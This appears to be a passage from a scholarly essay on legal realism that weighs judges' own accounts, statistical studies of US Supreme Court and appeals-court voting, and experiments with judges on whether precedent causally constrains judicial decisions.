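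Hutcheson describes judges as having less freedom when they choose legal categories. A judge looks for a category that will support the result he wants, and he "will feel uncomfortable" if he can't find one that at least seems to fit. He may come close to inventing a category, but he can never quite do so, because a new one has to take its place among those that already exist. Hutcheson believed that the law limits which hunches a judge can comfortably act on.

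### Frank's formula

Jerome Frank turned such confessions into a general theory in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930) and in his 1931 articles, which he wrote after nineteen years of practicing law. He wrote that, on the conventional view, rules multiplied by facts give decisions. In the formula that Leiter quotes, Frank replaced the rules and facts with the stimuli affecting the judge and the judge's personality. The multiplication is a figure of speech meaning that each affects the decision through the other. Rules can be among the stimuli, and Frank claimed only that they do not, to any large extent, control what judges do.

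In this theory, a judge's personality influences which witnesses he believes and what he considers fair on the facts as he sees them. Frank illustrated the first influence with a contempt case in which the Supreme Court had to decide whether a sheriff had helped a mob lynch his prisoner. A commissioner took the testimony, and the justices all read the same written record. They agreed on the law but split five to three on the facts. The majority thought only one conclusion was possible, while the dissenters found no material evidence against the sheriff.

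A lawyer advising a client has to predict the outcome before there is any testimony. Frank gave the example of a landlord who wants to remove a tenant when the lease ends. If the tenant offers no defense, the landlord will win. But the tenant may produce witnesses, honest or not, who say that the landlord agreed to renew. Even if the written lease and the rules about leases are clear, nobody can tell whether a judge or jury will believe those witnesses. Frank concluded that "all future lawsuits are gambles", including those about property and commerce, where other scholars thought that fixed rules made results certain.

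Frank's main opponent, the law professor John Dickinson, pointed to the rule that a will needs two witnesses. He argued that if a will has only one signature, the rule decides the case automatically. Frank replied that the rule applies only if the judge thinks two people witnessed the will, and that somebody can always dispute that. He also doubted that precise rules prevent lawsuits, because a precise rule can serve as a "perjury chart" that shows a dishonest witness exactly what to say.

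All this concerns the certainty of outcomes more than the force of precedent. A court that believes a liar may still follow precedent faithfully. Precedents also determine which disputes of fact can affect the result. If the state's highest court has held that a spoken promise to renew a lease does not bind a landlord, Johnson gains nothing by testifying that he heard one. He may instead claim to have received a letter, as Frank would expect, but the precedent has made his lie harder to tell, because he must now produce the letter or explain its absence. Frank conceded that a clear rule removes doubt about one component of a decision, but he thought too many others remained. He had no figures to show how often they mattered.

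### Could a lawyer still predict decisions?

Frank's conclusion was a problem for the realists who hoped to predict decisions from types of situation or the customs of a trade. If he was right, Oliphant could sort every promise not to compete correctly and still be unable to tell the baker whether she would win. Frank suggested that the realists disagreed because their experience differed. He, Hutcheson and Leon Green had all spent years in trial courts, and they had less hope than Oliphant or Llewellyn of reducing the personal element in judging.

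Part of the conflict between Llewellyn and Frank disappears if they were describing different courts. Llewellyn's later list of steadying factors includes the fixed trial record, which spares appellate judges from watching witnesses and deciding whom to believe. But Frank thought appeals were unpredictable too, and wrote that their outcomes often depend on which judges happen to hear the case.

If the result depends on which judge is sitting, a lawyer who knows the judges can forecast it better than one who knows only the rules. Leiter notes that good forecasts are possible even without knowing the causes. A lawyer who has seen a judge decide for tenants in twenty-seven of thirty similar disputes can advise the next tenant without knowing about the judge's childhood. Personality makes decisions unpredictable only if the judge is inconsistent or the lawyer can't learn in time who the judge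 will be. The second problem is serious for a lawyer drafting a ten-year lease, because nobody knows who will hear a dispute about it.

### Cardozo's account

Cardozo described his work on New York's highest court in lectures at Yale, published as *The Nature of the Judicial Process* (1921). In the last lecture, *Adherence to Precedent*, he divided his court's cases into three groups. A majority could reasonably be decided only one way. In a considerable share of the others, the rule was certain and only its application was doubtful. For example, a traveler must look for trains before crossing a railroad, but the judges might have to study the landscape to see whether anything had blocked his view. In the third group, which was small but not negligible, plausible arguments supported either side, and the decision would shape later law.

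Cardozo devoted most of his lectures to the third group, and he warned that this might make judges seem freer than they are. His estimate of how many cases the law settles is still one judge's impression. Llewellyn put the figure at eight in ten, and neither man had a method for deciding which cases to count.

His account of how the court assigned judges to cases is more informative. The court had ten judges, and seven heard each case. He wrote that on a close question, one week's seven might decide a case differently from the next week's if both were considering it for the first time. Suppose six of the ten favor a customer and four favor the business she is suing. The business wins only if all four of its supporters hear the case, which happens in 20 of the 120 possible groups of seven, or one in six. If the court drew each group at random and every judge voted as he liked, two groups facing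 the same question would disagree about 28 percent of the time (2 × 1/6 × 5/6).

Cardozo thought it would be intolerable for the court's rulings to change whenever its membership changed from week to week. The judges had to "stand by the errors of our brethren of the week before", whether they liked them or not. This is testimony that precedent causally constrained them. It also supports Frank's point that results depend on who happens to be on the bench, but only for the first case, if later groups of judges follow the first group's ruling.

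Cardozo did not claim that judges always behave this way. He described how courts had professed to follow an old rule about contracts under seal while making so many exceptions and distinctions that little of it remained. He also described what happened after the federal decision that put cars outside the rule of *Thomas v. Winchester*. A trial judge, bound by vertical precedent, followed that decision and dismissed an injured man's claim against Cadillac. By the time the claim returned to the federal appeals court, Cardozo's court had decided *MacPherson*. Horizontal precedent did not stop the appeals court from overruling its own earlier decision, following *MacPherson* and reviving the claim.

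Cardozo took a position between Frank and the orthodox view on whether judges choose the result before the principle. He quoted the French jurist Saleilles as saying that a judge first wills the result and finds the principle afterwards. Cardozo thought this too sweeping because it exaggerates how freely judges choose, but he welcomed it as a corrective to the belief that judging is perfectly objective. He had seen no crude favoritism among his colleagues, but he thought judges have "subconscious loyalties" to the groups in which birth, education and occupation have placed them. These loyalties are closer to the shared causes that interested Llewellyn and Radin than to the individual quirks that interested Frank. Cardozo expected the remaining eccentricities of different judges to balance one another.

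### Later judges

Judges from England and Canada gave a more confident account when a law journal asked them about Llewellyn's *The Common Law Tradition*. In *The "Reckonability" of Appeals*, Slesser, Ilsley and Kelly (1963) all defended the ordinary view of precedent. Slesser, a former English appeal judge, reported that the theory of the hunch was almost unknown in Britain. Ilsley, the chief justice of Nova Scotia, believed that Canadian judges were scrupulous about holdings and distinctions, though he admitted he had not studied the question. He also thought that strict precedent sometimes drives appellate courts to distinguish cases too ingeniously. Kelly, an appeal judge in Ontario, wrote that a judge must do legal justice rather than follow his personal philosophy, and may use his own views only to choose between meanings that the text of the law allows.

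Kelly's statement describes a duty, and judges can sincerely accept a duty without always fulfilling it. Frank had similarly accused Dickinson of treating how judges ought to decide as how they do decide. But Kelly's statement is still some evidence, because a judge who believes he must give up a result the law forbids is more likely to do so than one who doesn't think the law binds him. His sense of duty may therefore help cause his decisions.

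### Finding a conclusion and justifying it

Kent and Hutcheson mainly confess to reaching a conclusion first and finding the legal grounds later. How a judge discovers an answer is a separate question from whether the precedents justify it, just as a mathematician may guess a theorem long before she can prove it. The precedents may also have affected the decision, since a judge who starts with a conclusion can still abandon it when she finds no legal grounds for it.

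Suppose a judge forms a view of a hundred appeals before she opens a law book. In sixty of them, the precedents would support either side. In the other forty they support only one, and her first view agrees with them in thirty-five. In the remaining five, she changes her mind and follows the precedents. She could truthfully write, like Kent, that she nearly always found principles to suit her view, because she did so in ninety-five cases. Another judge with the same first views could write the same sentence even if he defied the precedents in those five cases. Only their decisions in those five would distinguish the two judges.

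The sentence also doesn't explain why the first judge's instincts were right in thirty-five of the forty cases. *A Revised View of the Judicial Hunch* (Berger, 2013) draws on research that defines intuition as recognizing a pattern stored in memory, and *Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition* (Ralli, 2025) likewise treats it as a skill. Judges learn many of their patterns by reading cases. Kent had spent years digesting new English reports as they appeared, and Hutcheson had been a lawyer or a judge for twenty-nine years. Precedent may therefore have shaped their sense of justice before they looked anything up. But a hunch can also come from commercial experience, class loyalty or prejudice, and it may feel the same to the judge whatever its source.

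Hutcheson gives a reason to doubt that judges can tell by introspection what causes their decisions. Once he has decided a case, he writes, the path that led him there is "wholly lost to view", and he quotes the psychologist William James to the same effect. If he is right, his report that the hunch came before the opinion is fairly reliable, but his account of what caused the hunch is not. Cardozo also had little hope of stating the formula by which he decided cases, and a judge can't report a loyalty that is truly subconscious. Nor can a judge looking back on his own work compare his written reasons with the facts that actually changed his decision, as experimenters can.

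Judges also have motives for what they disclose. An admission that hunches decide cases seems credible because it could embarrass the judge, but Hutcheson's also flatters judges who follow hunches by comparing them to Newton and the great mathematicians. Kent was writing privately to an admirer, so he had less reason to defend his court and more reason to show off.

Colleagues and clerks can supply some of what the judges leave out, because they may hear a judge's first view before the opinion is written. In a tribute that Leiter quotes, Sam Sparks recalls that Homer Thornberry, a federal appeals judge, had a strong sense of right and wrong. When the law seemed to block the result he thought fair, Thornberry argued with his clerks or fellow judges until he was satisfied that his decision was both fair and consistent with the law. On this account, his sense of fairness came first, but he would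 not act on it until he had dealt with the legal obstacle. A determined judge may keep arguing until he finds a way around the law, so a record of how often Thornberry gave up the result he first thought fair would be better evidence of constraint than the arguments themselves.

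## Statistical studies of real courts

Political scientists have studied whether precedent changes what judges decide by counting how justices who dissented from a decision vote when the same question returns to their court. The dissent is a public record of the result the justice preferred, and in the later case she can accept the decision she opposed or keep voting against it. This method does not rely on judges' own accounts.

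### Do dissenters come to accept decisions they opposed?

Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth published the best-known statistical study in 1996, "The Influence of Stare Decisis on the Votes of United States Supreme Court Justices". A justice who joined a decision and votes the same way in a later case may be following precedent or may still agree with the decision. Segal and Spaeth therefore studied justices who had dissented from landmark decisions and checked whether they accepted those decisions in later cases on the same issue. SCOTUSblog gives the example of a justice who dissented from *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that recognized a constitutional right to abortion, and kept dissenting when the Court returned to the question.

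Rosenberg reports in *Justice's Illusion* that 90.8 percent of all 346 votes matched the preference the justice had revealed by dissenting. In the other 9.2 percent, or 32 votes, the justice switched to the precedent's position. Every justice except Stewart and Powell voted by preference more than 80 percent of the time. Three of Stewart's six switches came from one case, and so did all five of Powell's. Those eight votes are a quarter of all the switches.

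The count tests the causal version of the no-constraint claim only for horizontal precedent. Taken literally, the claim is false if precedent caused even one of the 32 switches. It probably caused some, although a justice may also have switched because she changed her mind about the issue. The more important finding is that switches were so rare. The count has no bearing on the Core Claim, because Segal and Spaeth compared the influence of precedent with that of each justice's policy preferences rather than with that of the facts of the dispute. A justice who votes by policy preference is closer to the popular picture of realism that Leiter rejects.

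The 9.2 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how often the landmark decision settled the later case. The Supreme Court chooses which cases to hear, and Kritzer and Richards (2003), in *Jurisprudential Regimes and Supreme Court Decisionmaking*, argue that it ends up with exactly those that precedent cannot decide mechanically. This is an extreme form of the selection that fills appeals with doubtful disputes. Suppose the landmark settled the question in only a fifth of the 346 votes, or about 69. If all 32 switches were among them, dissenters followed precedent in 46 percent of the votes where it settled the question. That rate falls to 9.2 percent if the landmark settled the question every time. The votes alone can't show which figure is closer to the truth. They also can't test the indeterminacy claim, since the Court may overrule itself and a justice who keeps voting against a precedent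 isn't necessarily breaking any rule.

One would also expect precedent to have the least effect in landmark decisions. Stephenson (2009), in *Legal Realism for Economists*, draws from the realists a model of a judge who cares both about who wins and about how hard it is to write a legally persuasive opinion. Suppose that getting around the precedent in either an abortion case or a tax case would take 4 units of a justice's effort and reputation. If she values her preferred result at 10 units in the abortion case and 2 in the tax case, she will get around the abortion precedent and follow the tax precedent. In this model, radical skepticism is the special case in which every outcome is equally hard to justify.

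The model predicts that precedent constrains justices more in cases they care less about. In *Majority Rule or Minority Will*, a book that followed their article, Spaeth and Segal concluded that justices are "hardly ever influenced by precedent", but they detected some low-level influence in the Court's least salient decisions.

### Can precedent matter without changing votes?

Knight and Epstein (1996), in *The Norm of Stare Decisis*, replied that votes are the wrong evidence for judging whether precedent constrains justices. In their account, a justice has a rule she would like to establish, but because other people expect justices to respect precedent, she modifies her position to get as close to that rule as the norm allows. The norm then affects what she argues and how far her opinion goes, even if she votes for the same side as she would have without it.

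Suppose a justice dissented from the bicycle decision because she thinks a sign on the wall should always protect a business. In the coat case, she would like to overrule that decision, but to respect the norm she votes for the restaurant only on the ground that its cloakroom was free. Segal and Spaeth's method would count this as a vote for her preference, unconstrained by precedent. But because of the norm, repair shops that charge for their services must still pay for the bicycles they carelessly lose. Without it, her opinion would have released them too.

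Knight and Epstein supported their account by counting how often attorneys used precedents and other authorities in their briefs, how often justices appealed to precedent in their private conferences and in their opinions, and how often the Court altered its precedents. The briefs and opinions are weak evidence against a realist, since Oliphant and Frank never denied that lawyers and judges cite cases. The conferences are better evidence because only the justices attend. A justice might still cite a precedent there just to win over a colleague, but that would be pointless unless some colleagues cared about precedent.

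According to SCOTUSblog, the Supreme Court has overturned an average of at least three past decisions a term since 1946, a small number for a court that was deciding about ninety cases a term in the early 1990s. This fits a norm of following precedent, but overruling would also be rare if the Court could narrow precedents whenever it liked, because it would then have little need to overrule them.

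Knight and Epstein give good reason to think that Segal and Spaeth's test misses some constraint, but their counts don't measure how much. A measurement would require knowing what opinion the same justice would have written without the norm of following precedent. *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, the 1992 decision that reconsidered *Roe*, shows how difficult this is. Justices O'Connor, Kennedy and Souter kept what they called *Roe*'s central holding, despite any "personal reluctance" they might have felt. They replaced its rules for each trimester of pregnancy with a test that O'Connor had proposed in an earlier dissent. The Court then upheld a 24-hour waiting period and struck down a requirement that a wife notify her husband. Scalia objected in dissent that the trimester rules had been just as central to *Roe* as the part the Court kept.

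Rosenberg concludes from *Casey* that justices manipulate precedent to make their own policies look legitimate. That may explain why the Court upheld the waiting period, which earlier decisions would not have allowed. It doesn't explain why the three justices kept the right to abortion if, as they hinted, some of them might have rejected it as a new question. If they would have rejected it, precedent preserved the right until the Court overruled *Roe* in 2022; if not, precedent made much less difference. Their opinion doesn't show which is true, because it would have read much the same either way.

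A more systematic way to study opinions is to track how the Court treats every precedent the lawyers cite. In *The U.S. Supreme Court's Incorporation and Interpretation of Precedent*, Spriggs and Hansford (2002) listed the 10,842 Supreme Court precedents since 1946 that the briefs mentioned in the 182 cases the Court decided in its 1991 and 1995 terms, about sixty per case. They then used *Shepard's Citations*, a reference work that classifies how each later opinion treats an earlier one, to see which precedents the majority had followed, which it had distinguished, limited or overruled, and which it had left alone.

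Ideology mattered, since the Court was more likely to rely on precedents close to the majority's views. But it was also more likely to rely on precedents that were legally relevant to the dispute or that it had relied on before. Precedents that the Court had treated negatively in the past were more likely to receive strong negative treatment. Spriggs and Hansford take this as evidence that the Court's past treatment of a precedent influences the justices now, contrary to the theory that they simply vote their attitudes. But the same pattern could arise without that influence. If a precedent states a sensible rule, justices in 1975 and 1995 may both approve of it for that reason, much as Moore thought that two judges might both respond to a local custom.

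Lawyers' opinions of a precedent also seem to matter. In *The Decision To Depart (or Not) From Constitutional Precedent*, Epstein, Landes and Liptak (2015) examined when the Roberts Court departed from its precedents. They found only inconclusive support for the common belief among lawyers and justices that the Court does so more readily in constitutional cases. Criticism of the precedent by lower courts and lawyers was a stronger and more consistent predictor. This fits Barber's view that the legal community's expectations give precedent much of its force, although the critics may just be good at noticing which precedents the justices already dislike.

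### Do votes change when the legal test changes?

In *Jurisprudential Regimes in Supreme Court Decision Making*, Richards and Kritzer (2002) looked instead for the influence of precedent in how justices analyze cases, without expecting a precedent to dictate the next result. They thought a major decision can establish a "jurisprudential regime", which guides which features of a case the justices consider and how closely they examine the government's reasons. Justices with political attitudes create these regimes, which then affect how the same justices vote.

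Their main example was freedom of speech. In two 1972 decisions, *Chicago Police Department v. Mosley* and *Grayned v. Rockford*, the Court distinguished laws that restrict speech because of its content from laws that apply whatever the speaker says. For example, a ban on picketing near schools that exempts labor disputes regulates content, so the Court examines the city's reasons strictly, while a ban on all loud noise near schools during classes faces an easier test. If the new doctrine influenced the justices, this distinction should have affected their votes more after 1972 than before.

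Richards and Kritzer fitted a statistical model to the votes before and after the change and used a Chow test to check whether one set of weights could describe both periods equally well. They concluded that the weights had changed. Kritzer and Richards obtained a similar result for cases about government and religion, where the predictors of the Court's decisions differed before and after a change of doctrine, roughly as the new doctrine would suggest.

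This design tests the causal version of the no-constraint claim, and it can detect effects that a count of dissenters would miss. For example, a conservative justice may still vote for the government more often than a liberal one, even as both become more suspicious of laws that regulate content. But the timing alone does not show that the precedent caused the change. Justices Powell and Rehnquist joined the Court in January 1972, only months before the two decisions. And if the justices had already come to care more about content, that shift may explain both the doctrine and the later votes.

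Lax and Rader (2010), in *Legal Constraints on Supreme Court Decision Making*, found a more basic problem with the statistics. The usual test treats each vote as independent evidence, even though votes in the same case tend to be correlated because all nine justices have read the same briefs about the same facts. Votes in the same term also tend to be correlated.

The size of the error depends on how strongly votes in the same case are correlated. If each case has m votes and the correlation between any two of them is r, a simple average of N votes is about as precise as an average of N / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent votes. For example, if a researcher has 50 cases with nine votes each and the correlation is 0.5, the 450 votes are equivalent to only 450 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 90 independent ones. The true margin of error is then √5, or about 2.2, times as large as it would be if the votes were independent.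 A difference that seemed to be three standard errors from zero, and so very unlikely to be due to chance, is really only about 1.3 standard errors from zero, which chance produces quite often.

Lax and Rader used a randomization test instead. The test repeatedly divides the data into artificial "before" and "after" groups and checks how often they differ as much as the real groups before and after *Grayned*. If they often do, the real difference is poor evidence that *Grayned* changed the justices' votes. They found little evidence with this test that precedents affect the justices' votes.

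In *Taking and testing jurisprudential regimes seriously*, Kritzer and Richards answered that the Chow test was only one part of their case. They had also compared the real date of each change with other possible dates and required the changes in voting to match what the new doctrine called for. This requirement excludes some accidental results, but an accidental change can also run in the expected direction, so the requirement doesn't remove the problem that there are fewer independent observations than votes.

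Lax and Rader seem to be right on the narrow statistical point. But their result doesn't establish that precedent has no effect, because a test with few independent cases will often miss a moderate effect. The Supreme Court may not decide enough free-speech cases to settle the question this way. Cape and Kastellec (2026), in *Precedent and Bargaining on the U.S. Supreme Court*, still describe the strength of horizontal precedent among the justices as debated, though they see consistent evidence that lower courts generally respect the Court's decisions.

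### Do lower courts comply?

Lower courts should provide a better test of the claim that precedent does not causally constrain judges, since their judges cannot overrule the Supreme Court. In *Strategic Defiance and Compliance in the U.S. Courts of Appeals* (2010), Westerland, Segal and colleagues drew a random sample of 500 Supreme Court decisions from the 1953 to 1990 terms. They used *Shepard's* to classify more than 10,000 later treatments of those decisions by federal appeals courts through 2000. About half the treatments complied with the precedent, 21 percent were neutral, and 29 percent deviated from it.

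Most of the negative treatments counted in the 29 percent distinguished the precedent, which a lower court may properly do, so the figure is not a rate of disobedience. The researchers acknowledge this objection and point out that *Shepard's* itself classes distinguishing as a negative treatment. Changes in these percentages across conditions are more informative than the percentages themselves.

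The researchers placed judges and justices on a common scale from liberal to conservative and asked which ideological differences predicted how an appeals court would treat a precedent. After they controlled for the distance between the Supreme Court that issued the precedent and the current Supreme Court, the appeals judges' own distance from the precedent made no detectable difference. The estimated effect was −0.07 with a standard error of 0.10, so the data are compatible with effects from about −0.26 to 0.12. That range includes small effects but excludes one as large as the −0.64 they estimated for the distance between the two Supreme Courts. If appeals judges simply voted their politics and found reasons afterward, their own politics should have mattered more than this.

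It is less clear that the precedent itself constrained the appeals judges. When the current Supreme Court was ideologically close to the one that had issued the decision, the estimated chance in the model that an appeals court would comply was 54 percent. When the two were far apart, that chance fell to about 41 percent, and the chance that the court would deviate rose from 25 to 37 percent. A precedent still binds lower courts just as much after new justices join the Supreme Court, so the appeals judges seem to have responded partly to what the current justices would want.

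The researchers' example is *Dickerson*, a 1999 case in which a federal appeals court declined to follow *Miranda*, the 1966 decision that requires police to warn suspects of their rights. On the common scale, both the appeals panel and the Supreme Court of 1999 were well to the right of the Court that decided *Miranda*, so the panel may have expected its ruling to survive. The Supreme Court reversed it in 2000 by seven votes to two and reaffirmed *Miranda*. Chief Justice Rehnquist, long a critic of *Miranda*, wrote the opinion and relied on precedent. One case can't settle how often this happens, but Rehnquist deferred to a precedent he had criticized, which Segal and Spaeth found that dissenters rarely do.

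Fear of reversal does not obviously explain compliance, since the Supreme Court hears and reverses well under 1 percent of lower-court cases. An appeals court's own earlier treatments of a precedent strongly predicted its next one, which surprised the researchers because their theory treated lower courts as agents of the current Supreme Court. With the ideology of the two Supreme Courts held constant, the chance of a positive treatment rose from 43 percent with no earlier positive treatments to 64 percent after ten and more than 91 percent after thirty. Either appeals judges follow their own court's earlier readings, which would be horizontal precedent, or some precedents are easier to apply than others and keep receiving the same treatment.

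### Predicting outcomes from facts

Oliphant's program suggests another test. If judges respond to facts in a regular way, a researcher who records the facts of past cases should be able to predict the results of others. Segal (1984), in *Predicting Supreme Court Cases Probabilistically*, tried this on the Supreme Court's decisions about police searches from 1962 to 1981, which most experts considered confused. He recorded how intrusive each search was, what justification the police had beforehand, and a few mitigating circumstances. He then estimated how much each factor changed the probability that the Court would find the search reasonable.

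He used a probit model, which adds up the weights of the facts in a case and converts the total into a probability using the normal distribution. In an invented example, a warrantless search of a home scores −1.0, which gives the police a 16 percent chance of winning. A lawful arrest adds 0.8, which raises the score to −0.2 and the chance to 42 percent. Because every fact affects the probability but no single fact decides the case, two cases can have different results without being inconsistent, even if no short rule covers both.

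Segal found the decisions "much more ordered" than scholars had believed, and nearly all the weights had the sign he expected. These results support Oliphant's hope that a pattern would appear once scholars sorted cases by their facts, but they do little to support the Core Claim, because the law already makes most of these facts relevant. Segal's finding that the Court favored the federal government over the states is more suggestive, but federal prosecutors may have brought stronger cases.

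Jonathan Kastellec's 2007 study of confessions, which Stephenson describes, comes closer to separating what courts do from what they say. Between 1946 and 1966, federal appeals courts officially had to consider all the circumstances of a confession, a test that critics called unpredictable. Kastellec used a statistical method that sorts cases by a sequence of yes-or-no questions. The first was whether the circumstances were likely to coerce the suspect, for example through force or long isolation. If so, the next question was whether anything mitigated them, such as a waiver of rights. If not, the next question was whether the police had obtained the confession through some other illegal act, such as an unlawful search. These three questions correctly sorted almost 90 percent of the cases.

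The pattern changed after *Miranda*. From 1967 to 1971, courts almost always admitted a confession if there were mitigating circumstances. Without them, courts excluded the confession if the police had given no warning, and otherwise looked at the suspect's personal characteristics. This is some evidence of vertical constraint, because the warning became important just after the Supreme Court had required it, though the courts did not apply *Miranda* exactly as written. Between 1972 and 1981, the warning no longer helped to predict outcomes, although the official doctrine had not changed substantially. A realist could take this to mean that judges had stopped caring about warnings. It could also mean that *Miranda* had worked and the police were giving the warning nearly every time, so it no longer distinguished one case from another.

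The best evidence of this type for the Core Claim itself is a 2008 study by Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, which Stephenson also reports. They examined construction disputes under the economic loss rule, which bars people from suing for carelessness when they have lost only money, without injury or property damage. The judges' willingness to apply the rule depended partly on facts the rule does not mention, such as a large difference in economic power between the parties. Oliphant had this kind of fact in mind, but a narrower, unwritten rule could also explain the pattern.

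The results of all such studies depend on where the researcher gets the facts. A court that has decided to admit a confession may write that detectives questioned the suspect over two days with breaks for meals. If it had decided to exclude the same confession, it might have written that they held him for thirty-six hours without a lawyer. A model that takes its facts from the published opinion can therefore seem to predict the result when it is only detecting how the judge chose to present it. Frank would have expected this. Researchers can reduce the problem by using the trial record or the briefs, although the trial judge and the lawyers also select facts.

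A safer method is to make the prediction before the court decides. *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* did this for every case argued in the Court's 2002 term, comparing a statistical model's predictions with those of legal specialists. The model used only general characteristics of the cases, yet it predicted 75 percent of the outcomes correctly and did better than the specialists. This result counts against the view that expert knowledge of precedent is the best guide to what the Supreme Court will do. But the Court usually reverses more decisions than it affirms, so somebody who always predicted a reversal would have been right more often than not. And since the model ignored most of the details of each dispute, its success supports the view that decisions have regular causes, but not Oliphant's view that those causes lie in the facts.

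Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, extended this kind of forecasting to more than 240,000 votes in 28,000 cases. They used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and tested it on cases not used to build it. The model is therefore much less likely to have succeeded by fitting the peculiarities of particular cases. A fair test of a language model has to be stricter and use only decisions issued after its training data ends, because a model trained on a published opinion may have memorized who won.

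In a recent study, Cape and Kastellec used data from 1953 to 2023 to predict when the Supreme Court would limit, distinguish or overrule its own precedents. They measured the ideological distance between the Court that set each precedent and the Court that later treated it. The best measure placed each opinion at the ideological middle of the majority that joined it, rather than at the views of its author or the middle of the whole Court. This distance helps to predict negative treatment, which counts against the idea that the justices treat all precedents with equal respect. But the finding is compatible with Knight and Epstein's norm, because a justice who feels bound to work within the precedents would also spend most of her effort narrowing the ones she dislikes.

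## Experiments with judges and with language models

Experiments are the most direct test of the Core Claim because researchers can vary both the precedent and a legally irrelevant fact, then randomly assign each judge a version of the case. Court records can't show how a judge would have decided the same dispute under a different precedent.

Most earlier experiments with judges did not vary the law. For example, Rachlinski (2015), in *Heart Versus Head*, asked whether judges can put aside their feelings about litigants, as their oaths require. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, report that previous experiments had measured only biases. They suggest that varying the law is difficult when the subjects are experts who already know it.

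### A war-crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, avoided this difficulty by choosing law that American judges rarely meet. They gave 32 federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The defendant, the top general of a country bordering Bosnia, had sent ammunition, fuel and officers to an armed group there that he knew was killing civilians. The trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting the group's crimes. The prosecution conceded that he had not "specifically directed" his help at the crimes. The tribunal's statute does not define aiding and abetting, so the judges had to decide whether the law required specific direction.

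The experimenters varied the defendant and the precedent. Some judges read about Horvat, a Croat who regretted the bloodshed and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. Others read about Vuković, a Serb who later chaired a nationalist party and told the court he was sorry only that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. Neither man's attitude after the war affects whether he was guilty.

Some judges received the *Vasiljević* precedent, which favored the general. It described aiding and abetting as requiring specific direction, but only to contrast it with another basis of liability. The rest received *Šainović*, which rejected the requirement after a long discussion. Its defendant, however, had served in the same army as the killers and had been at the scene. In the briefs, which Spamann and Klöhn reproduce in their *Online Appendix* (2026), the prosecution argues that the passage in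 *Vasiljević* is quoted out of context. The defense argues that the point was irrelevant to the result in *Šainović* and that the facts of that case were different.

The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but they upheld the Serb's conviction 45 percentage points more often than the Croat's. Law professors who answered a survey had expected the precedent to influence the judges more than the defendant's character would. According to the appendix, seven of the seventeen judges who had the Croat's case upheld the conviction. If thirteen of the other fifteen upheld the Serb's, which fits the reported gap, a difference that large would occur by chance only about 1 percent of the time.

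The finding about precedent is much less secure. Among the seventeen judges who had the Croat's case, three of six upheld the conviction when the precedent favored him, and four of eleven did so when it was against him. This is the opposite of what a precedent effect would produce, but the groups are tiny. If *Šainović* raised the chance of upholding a conviction from 50 to 75 percent, an experiment with fourteen judges reading one precedent and eighteen the other would still miss the effect about two times in three.

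It is also unclear which facts about the defendants moved the judges, because the two versions differed in more than remorse. The Serb had supported the siege of Sarajevo, which American judges would probably remember, and the Croat had supported a similar siege of the less famous Mostar. The Croat had learned of the atrocities at meetings with NATO about enforcing a no-fly zone against Serbian violations, and some judges may have reacted to his work with their own country's alliance.

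### What the judges wrote

The judges also wrote short explanations of their decisions. Spamann and Klöhn report that these discussed precedent, other legal points and policy, but not the defendant's characteristics. The appendix contains one slight exception, a judge who upheld the Croat's conviction "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over". Otherwise, the explanations give no sign that the defendant's identity affected the decisions.

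This is better evidence of a gap between reasons and decisions than the confessions of Kent and Hutcheson, because it does not depend on introspection. It doesn't show that any particular judge was insincere. Each explanation could be an honest account of how the law looked to the judge who wrote it, and the pattern appears only when the two groups are compared.

The judges' explanations also support the indeterminacy claim. Fourteen judges received *Vasiljević*, and nine discussed it. Two followed it, and seven declined to, mostly because they considered the passage a dictum or thought the defense had taken it out of context. These seven used Llewellyn's strict reading and had good grounds for it.

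The judges who discussed *Šainović* in the Croat's case disagreed about it. One acquitted the Croat partly because, unlike him, the defendant in *Šainović* had commanded the guilty unit and been present at the crime. Another acknowledged that difference but dismissed it because modern communications let a general affect distant events. A third wrote that even if the key passage was a dictum, it was too well researched to ignore. All three positions are respectable, so one can't say that judges who departed from the precedent broke the law.

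Spamann and Klöhn called the precedent in their experiment weak, and they told the law professors that there was no strong precedent on point. But when Spamann and colleagues used *Šainović* again in a larger study, they described it as very strong despite the difference in facts.

### Seven countries

The larger study had 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States, including most of the American judges from the original study. For judges outside the United States, the researchers added a third precedent, a disguised version of the decision on which they had based the case. In that decision, the court acquitted a general on exactly the same facts, so the precedent covered the appeal even on Lücke's view that a precedent binds only in cases at least as strong.

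The table shows how much each change affected the share of judges who upheld the conviction. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the change had no effect.

| Comparison | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Precedent for conviction or same-facts precedent for acquittal | 6 points | 0.16 |
| Precedent for conviction or weak precedent for acquittal | 5 points | 0.19 |
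| Unsympathetic or sympathetic defendant | 9 points | 0.06 |

None of these differences is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. The clearest effect came from an irrelevant number in the instructions, which gave an example of 10, 25 or 40 years before the judges chose a prison sentence. Judges who saw a higher number tended to impose a longer sentence.

The published version, *Judges in the Lab* (2021), has "No Precedent Effects" in its subtitle, which is more than the data support. The researchers compared the odds that judges upheld the conviction after reading the precedent for conviction with the odds after reading the same-facts precedent for acquittal. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.7 to 4.0. If 75 percent of judges upheld the conviction under the precedent for acquittal, the odds would be 3 to 1. Multiplying them by 4 gives 12 to 1, or 92 percent.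 The study therefore can't rule out that precedent would change the decision of about one judge in six.

The nine-point effect of sympathy is also less general than it looks. If the gap among the 29 Americans in the pool was still about 45 points, and random assignment divided each country's judges evenly, the average gap among the other 270 judges was only about five points ((299 × 9 − 29 × 45) / 270), no larger than the estimated effect of precedent.

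Chinese judges likewise account for much of the precedent effect. *Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann 2019) reports the results for 48 Chinese judges separately. Sixty percent of those who read the same-facts precedent reversed the conviction, compared with 14 and 18 percent of those who read the other two. By contrast, every Indian judge who read the precedent for acquittal upheld the conviction.

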